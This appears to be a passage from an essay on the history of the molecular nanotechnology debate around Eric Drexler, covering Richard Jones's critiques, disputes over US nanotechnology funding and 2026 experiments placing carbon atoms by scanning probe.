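In his Soft Machines post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones called *Nanosystems* a carefully written book with no obvious errors, but said that many vital components were still "black boxes" and that even Drexler's supporters disagreed about how to begin. Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who manipulates single molecules, added in the comments that nobody had yet demonstrated even one of the chemical steps in the book.

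### Marginalised on two fronts

Few of Drexler's critics had studied his designs this closely. Moriarty thought he and Jones belonged to a small minority of physicists who had read *Nanosystems*. He said most of the scientists at a recent workshop knew nothing of Drexler's work beyond grey goo. If he was right, technical arguments can explain only part of why Drexler lost his standing.

In a Soft Machines post about the nanotechnology debate, Jones also wrote that Drexler's idea had been "marginalised on two fronts". Companies wanted to sell incremental products such as sunscreen and treated fabric, and talk of molecular factories made them look less credible to customers and investors. Scientists were working on evolutionary nanotechnology and had grants under the new label without needing Drexler's programme. Jones asked whether both groups were dismissing Drexler too eagerly.

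In *Cargo Cult Science*, the consultant Tim Harper describes a business forum he attended in Spain that stopped when angry academics berated a speaker for showing a picture of a desktop nanofactory. One of them called it "just irresponsible". Over dinner, some of the best-known people in the field compared the Foresight Institute to a cult. Jones encountered similar feelings at a British science meeting in 2004, where Mark Welland, the head of Cambridge's nanotechnology centre, was upset that another speaker had not been critical enough of Drexler.

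However, not all business people wanted to drop the futuristic images. When Jones criticised pictures of tiny submarines in the bloodstream at a conference, a prominent figure in British nanotechnology business objected that such a picture was a useful metaphor if it helped the public understand drug delivery. This fits Jones's broader account of the economy of promises, in which modest products gain glamour from grander ones.

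Nordmann, the philosopher on whom Jones drew in his essay on promises, had a different reason for wanting less talk of extreme futures. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised ethical debates about technologies that would remove human physical and mental limits. Such debates typically begin with the claim that certain consequences would follow if a technology became possible. People then discuss the consequences as though they were on their way, forgetting that nobody has shown the technology to be possible. This lends the technology credibility and takes attention away from existing research that needs it. In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Rip repeated the warning against "speculative ethics" while insisting that the ethics of nanotechnology mattered.

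Grey goo fits the pattern Nordmann described, although he was writing about human enhancement. Drexler raised it as a warning, but it also made his machines seem powerful. The weakness in Nordmann's argument is that somebody has to decide which futures are too remote to discuss. Smalley was confident that he knew, but Jones's analysis suggests that he had not proved it.

### Credit for Drexler

By 2007 opinion had hardened against Drexler. Jones quotes Don Eigler of IBM, the first person to move individual atoms in a controlled way. Eigler said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". Yet Moriarty pointed out that Eigler and his colleagues had cited *Nanosystems* in a 2002 paper on molecular computing.

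Jones attributes Drexler's loss of standing partly to his ambiguous status. Drexler has a doctorate from MIT but never joined any of the scientific communities that work on the nanoscale. He writes very well for the public, but his popular books draw their authority from a technical work whose details few people have checked. His admirers include accomplished computer scientists and rich entrepreneurs, but he has also had close links with transhumanism and with cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Some popular histories of nanotechnology leave him out, which Jones calls "a serious mistake".

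Jones credits Drexler above all with seeing that living cells prove that sophisticated nanoscale machines are possible. He also acknowledges that *Engines of Creation* struck many readers as original, though he says one could argue that it recycled ideas from science fiction and gave laboratories little to work on. Moriarty denied that Drexler had inspired the field. Moriarty's own students had come to it through images of single atoms and the discovery of new forms of carbon, and Smalley made his famous discovery six years before he read Drexler. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but it does not affect Jones's case for keeping Drexler in the history, since Drexler's writings brought the word and the idea to a wide public.

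### The letters of 2004

After Jones's *Physics World* article, he and Drexler argued with each other directly, and much more politely than Drexler and Smalley had. The article had mocked a picture of a nanosubmarine, which Drexler said had nothing to do with his work. Jones accepted this, although he noticed the same picture on the Foresight Institute's website. Drexler also objected that Jones discussed friction, sticky surfaces and the jostling of molecules as if nobody had thought of them, when *Nanosystems* dealt with all three at length. In his published reply, Jones agreed that no reader of the book could think Drexler was unaware of these problems.

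Jones and Drexler agreed that machines modelled on biology were the best route in the short term, but disagreed about whether engineers using stiff materials could later far surpass the cell. Jones doubted it, because cells exploit the peculiarities of the nanoscale instead of working around them. His favourite example was ATP synthase, a rotary motor found in organisms from bacteria to elephants, which makes the molecule that cells use to store energy. The motor converts energy with nearly 100 per cent efficiency, while steam turbines and petrol engines seldom exceed 50 per cent.

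In an email that Jones summarised in Soft Machines' *Drexler responds*, Drexler objected that evolution had never had the chance to try machines that work without water. Jones conceded that a design is optimal only for a particular environment. He did not rule out that Drexler's machines might work in a vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero, but he was more interested in what works in water at room temperature, because he expected medicine to be one of the main uses. This argument is strongest against robots in the bloodstream and weaker against a sealed factory, which could keep water out, though its parts would still shake at room temperature.

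## Was the money hijacked, and did politics stop molecular manufacturing?

Some of Drexler's followers believe that scientists took money meant for his programme. Jones summarises their story to reject it in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Soft Machines, 2010). In the story, Feynman described a radical new technology in his 1959 lecture, Drexler popularised it as nanotechnology, and his vision inspired the US government to launch the NNI. Chemists and materials scientists then hijacked the initiative, spent the money on mundane products such as stain-resistant trousers, and ridiculed Drexler.

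This story contains two claims that need separate answers: that officials raised money on Drexler's promises and spent it on something else, and that politics is why nobody has built an assembler.

### The case for the story

Keiper argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2010 that the NNI had neglected Drexler, and quoted the main passage on The New Atlantis website. He wrote that none of the federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" that the National Research Council had called for in 2006. He added that members of Congress "certainly seemed to have Drexlerian nanotechnology in mind" when they voted for the spending. Keiper wanted the government to find out whether Drexler was right, and did not assume that he was.

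Politicians had heard of the idea, but that doesn't show that they voted money for it. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, by the anthropologist Toumey (2008), reports that when Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee in June 1992, Senator Al Gore said that Feynman had "essentially outlined the whole field". Gore was vice president when President Clinton announced the NNI, and Clinton's speech quoted Feynman on arranging atoms one by one.

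J. Storrs Hall made the charge against scientists in his *Parricide* essay for the Foresight Institute. The title comes from a joke about a man who kills his parents and then asks the court for mercy because he is an orphan. Jones had complained that the public expected too much of nanotechnology. Hall answered that people believed in Drexler's vision because thousands of scientists said they were working on "nanotechnology". He argued that Drexler's promises brought these scientists funding, investors' attention and the best students, without their having to make any promises themselves. Hall also wrote that there was a "strong if informal message" in universities against research that would lead to molecular manufacturing.

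In Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised*, Hall said that the NNI's basic science deserved all its funding. But he complained that a thousandth of the budget, about a million dollars, would have paid for a thorough feasibility study of molecular manufacturing, and that the possibility was "actively excluded".

Drexler's own account emphasizes researchers' fear more than their greed. In the letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) recalled that interest in existing research on small particles and thin coatings multiplied when researchers called it nanotechnology. The field grew "partly through relabeling" and partly through new programmes. But the public had come to associate the word with swarms of self-replicating robots. The researchers could not build these and did not want to be blamed for them, so they dismissed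 everything connected with Drexler as nonsense. He wrote that molecular manufacturing became a taboo subject in the United States for a decade, and that the NNI's founders spent "not one dime" on it. He did not claim credit for the research they funded instead, telling Toumey that those fields were much older than his work and had inherited only their name and some of the excitement from it.

### The study that Congress ordered

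The 2003 Act required the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to review the NNI every three years. It also required a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to manufacture things at the molecular scale. In self-assembly, molecules come together without a machine to position them, and chemists with ordinary grants were already studying it. Supporters of Drexler read the instruction more broadly. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, called the study a "Congressionally mandated investigation of molecular manufacturing".

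The Act's wording could have kept Drexler's proposal out, but the committee examined it anyway. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), discussed the subject under the title "Technical Feasibility of Site-Specific Chemistry for Large-Scale Manufacturing". According to Drexler's summary, which Keiper thought fair, the committee found that his analysis rested on accepted science but that only experiments could answer the critical questions. Drexler reported that the committee wrote that error rates, speed and energy efficiency, among other things, "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". It recommended funding for "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision".

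Drexler welcomed this as one competent review after twenty years, though it was not an endorsement. Keiper said in 2010 that no federal money had followed. Jones wrote the same month that he had "no doubt" the NNI had paid for some research on chemical reactions driven by scanning tunnelling microscopes. Both could be right if agencies paid for the technique without adopting Drexler's goal.

In the comments under Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal for molecular manufacturing, he would reject it but suggest $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years. Hall, a leading advocate, wanted something close to this and says that the NNI shut it out. His complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because Jones, a leading critic, also thinks a small study worthwhile.

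### Jones's reply

Jones called the hijacking story "misleading at almost every point". He described Feynman's lecture as an imaginative set of ideas with little in common except control on a small scale. Some have come true without Drexler's help. Modern computing depends on very small writing, and the lasers in DVD players depend on layers of material only atoms thick. Jones found only two ideas in the lecture that fed into Drexler's vision: a billion tiny factories working at once, and chemical synthesis by physical manipulation.

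Toumey had already shown that scientists paid little attention to the lecture. He found three citations of it in the 1960s and four in the 1970s, and the annual count stayed below ten until 1992. By then other people had invented the scanning tunnelling microscope and used it to move atoms. Heinrich Rohrer, one of the microscope's inventors, told Toumey that the lecture had influenced the work "not whatsoever". Don Eigler had read it before he moved his first atoms, but said it had not affected the technical side of his research. Drexler's 1981 paper also received fewer than ten citations a year until 2001.

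Toumey admits that his counts are incomplete and cannot measure influence through conversation. Michael Roukes, a physicist at Caltech, credits Feynman's lecture with inspiring two decades of his research, and a few protein designers acknowledge Drexler. Still, the evidence is strong that most of the field's important discoveries did not start with either Feynman or Drexler.

The hijacking charge, however, is about money, not laboratory work, and Toumey's findings may even support Hall. If the research owed so little to Feynman or Drexler, politicians who presented it as the fulfilment of Feynman's vision gave it undeserved glamour. But some scientists did not want the glamour. Stan Williams told Toumey that he had named his group at Hewlett-Packard "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word nanotechnology, and that he and others in the field adopted the word only because the public already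 used it so widely.

Jones also thought the story gave Drexler too little credit. Feynman had barely touched on biology, while Drexler's early writings drew on the ribosome and other machinery of the cell. Keiper agreed that emphasising Feynman can unfairly minimise Drexler's originality. This is a fair correction to the history of the idea, but it does not affect the argument about the budget.

Jones found the quarrel parochial. He estimated that the United States did between a quarter and a third of the world's nanotechnology research, and said that people in China, Korea and Japan were getting on with their work and didn't care about the American split. Even if he was right, Congress could still have paid for one kind of research and received another.

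So Jones's reply is better as intellectual history than as an answer to Keiper. It is also slightly at odds with his 2007 remark that Drexler's vision was perhaps useful to have in the background when the NNI was starting, since that would mean the initiative gained something from Drexler.

Despite the helpful atmosphere, "hijacked" is the wrong word for what happened to the money. The NNI's planners asked for funds for six existing agencies to spend across many sciences, and there is no sign that they ever set aside a sum for assemblers that somebody could later divert. A milder charge still holds, which is that the NNI's promoters borrowed the language of building atom by atom and then gave nothing to the person best known for it. Keiper seems to have settled for something similar. He told Jones that he would "still quibble" about the NNI but that they were otherwise not far apart.

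### Politics as an explanation

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular manufacturing by about 2025. Twenty years later, Jones returned to the subject in *The slow road to digital matter*, published on Soft Machines. He asked why molecular manufacturing had not arrived and considered political, practical and conceptual explanations.

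The political explanation is that a conservative scientific establishment blocked molecular manufacturing and moved the money to ordinary materials science. Jones concedes that the debates of the early 2000s were bad-tempered, but he doubts that senior scientists have so much power. He says that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is "a great route to career success". He adds that an American dispute would not have stopped other countries, and asks why China would not have developed molecular manufacturing by now if it were easy.

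The question about China refutes the idea that the technology was easy and only American politics stopped it. It is less useful against someone who thinks the technology is hard but possible, because a hard project can stall everywhere for lack of money. Other governments may also have copied American priorities.

In 2006 a British research council guaranteed £1.45 million for the best proposals from a week-long workshop on "matter compilation via molecular manufacturing". According to Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology in the UK*, the council asked Jones to direct the workshop. The American taboo clearly did not apply in Britain, but the sum was far too small to show what a determined national effort could do.

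Jones has a better argument about scientists' own choices. In the discussion of his six challenges, he denied that there was a political conspiracy and said that few researchers applied for money because few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". He compared it with DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers design strands of DNA that fold into chosen shapes. Nobody had announced a grand programme for that field, and some of its leaders struggled to get grants, yet Jones had just sifted through more than 500 papers citing a single 1998 article. A reader replied that the human genome project had already paid for many of the tools, and that molecular manufacturing was a dangerous career choice. The second point weakens Jones's argument, because scientists who fear for their careers will not apply, whatever they think of the physics.

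GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014) records his view that the science was very hard and that organised opposition had not held it back. He guessed that the world had invested about £1 billion in scanning tunnelling microscopy, a crucial tool for trying to build stiff nanoscale machines directly. But he now conceded a little, speculating that the competitive and specialised culture of American science works against grand visions like Drexler's and may have made Americans reluctant to name molecular manufacturing as a goal.

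Hall imagined a real programme that spent a billion dollars a year from 1989 on a thousand small teams. They would follow a scheme from Feynman's lecture in which machines build copies of themselves at a quarter of the size. Five steps would shrink a motor about a thousandfold, from the size of the one an engineer built in 1960 to win a prize from Feynman to the size of one in *Nanosystems*. Allowing four years for each step, Hall thought the chance of success by 2009 was at least even. He does not mention that Feynman had come to doubt the scheme by 1983, when, Toumey reports, he said of the shrinking machines, "I doubt that that's a sensible technique".

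### The practical difficulties

Jones finds it more convincing that Drexler and his followers underestimated how hard the work would be. In 2005 he listed six problems and suggested research on each.

One question is whether the parts would hold their shape. A gear a few nanometres wide is mostly surface, and the atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves. Experiments had shown that some small diamond clusters end up coated in graphite-like carbon. Designers had assumed a part would be stable if every atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was badly strained. Jones wanted proper quantum-mechanical calculations for the actual parts.

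Another is heat. At room temperature, every part and its mountings constantly flex. Drexler had calculated that the tip of a stiff molecular arm would wander by less than the width of an atom. Jones accepted the method but doubted that one steady tip meant a whole machine would work.

The machinery would also need an extremely clean vacuum, because stray molecules would stick to it and damage it. Yet a factory has to take in raw materials and let out products. Jones asked for a design for a rigid valve that would admit one kind of molecule and exclude oxygen and water with "100% efficiency". That was asking too much, because the laws of thermodynamics forbid perfect separation, as Jones himself replied when a reader suggested existing filters. Another reader proposed an extremely low error rate instead, which is a fairer test.

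The Nanofactory Collaboration, a project led by the proponents Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, eventually welcomed Jones's list of concerns and added them to its own catalogue of technical challenges. When Jones repeated some of his criticisms in a magazine article in 2008, Freitas and Merkle replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) that these were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They said that most tiny diamond crystals do not turn to graphite if chemists treat the surface properly, and that sealed housings would protect the gears. They also rejected the suggestion that fifteen years of intense research had produced little, saying that there had been "zero years" of such research on diamond-like machines.

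That last reply is their best, since nobody can infer much from the failure of a programme that never took place. But without the programme, nobody had tested the designs, and the fact that a crystal keeps its shape does not prove that a strained gear would. At a debate in Nottingham, the physicist Laurence Eaves had told the proponents that they kept dismissing showstoppers, but "I don't see any show-starters".

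### Carbon atoms in Ottawa

Jones's sixth challenge was to find a practical route from existing laboratory methods to molecular manufacturing, and by 2026 there was some progress to show. Freitas favoured using scanning probe microscopes to build directly with molecules. By 2006 he, Merkle and others had calculated that a tool containing a germanium atom could place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how something very similar was done on silicon. Freitas and Merkle were among its more than forty authors from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa.

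An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat sample. The Ottawa team instead scattered tall molecules over a surface and moved a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule acted as a tip. Each molecule is a small cage on three legs. At the top, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.

The researchers knock off the iodine with a voltage and then switch the voltage off. They push the chip towards the molecule and pull it back, going a twentieth of a nanometre further each time, until the exposed carbon bonds to a site they have prepared on the chip. When they pull the chip away, the bond to the germanium breaks and the carbon pair stays on the chip. Pushing was enough to cause this reaction, but it had not been enough to make two molecules react in the older experiment that Jones cited against Smalley.

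They placed a first pair of carbon atoms correctly in 184 of 197 attempts and a second pair beside it in 71 of 73. They then lengthened each pair into a chain of four, which worked in 45 of 49 attempts for the first and 27 of 32 for the second. At those rates, all four steps would succeed in a row about 70 per cent of the time and yield a pattern of eight carbon atoms. The largest pattern they made had eighteen carbon atoms.

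Success depends heavily on the tool and the surface. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, which limited planned sequences to about five steps. The team then made a tool for removing silicon by replacing the germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs. The new tool worked in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero.

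Jones wrote in *The slow road to digital matter* that he did not think there had been much progress on his six challenges. These results make that judgement out of date for the sixth. Smalley's claim that such chemistry could never be controlled also looks weaker, at least for these few reactions.

But an assembler is still a long way off. If each step worked 97 per cent of the time, a run of a hundred steps would succeed about once in twenty tries, and a useful product would need far more steps. Researchers would have to correct errors as they went, which Blue and colleagues have begun to do by picking up stray silicon atoms. Each tool molecule delivers only one pair of carbon atoms, and the carbon work took place at four degrees above absolute zero. The Ottawa researchers have not made a gear, so Jones's questions about stable parts and heat remain open.

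The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for the work, which supports Jones's claim that other countries were free to ignore the American quarrel. The funding also supports Freitas and Merkle, who had said that intense research needed adequate funding first.

### Biology and AI

Jones's conceptual explanation is his long-standing argument that Drexler took the wrong lessons from cells. The machines in cells exploit the stickiness and jostling of the nanoscale to assemble themselves and change shape. Jones says that researchers who followed biology more closely have got further. Ben Feringa shared a 2016 Nobel prize for work on molecular machines, and Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology. The particles that carried messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines came from the same tradition. Drexler also preferred to start from biology, and by 2010 Jones saw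 "very little difference" between them about which research was interesting.

Jones's explanation accounts better for why most scientists chose soft machines than for whether stiff ones can work. The success of soft machines does not prove that stiff ones must fail, and the Ottawa team built by mechanical positioning in a vacuum.

Enthusiasts in Silicon Valley expect a superhuman AI to develop molecular manufacturing quickly. Jones says this might be plausible if politics alone had caused the delay, but if the cause is a misreading of biology, "it's not clear that AI will help". Drexler takes the opposite view in the title of his essay *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, though he calls the article "a heads-up, not headline news".

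Jones leaves out his own practical explanation in this remark. Several of the tasks he set in 2005 were calculations, such as working out whether a given gear is stable or how a motor behaves when its mountings shake. Better software could help with those even if he is right about biology, and it could also help to design new tool molecules. Chemists would still have to make the molecules and test them on a surface, as the Ottawa team did.
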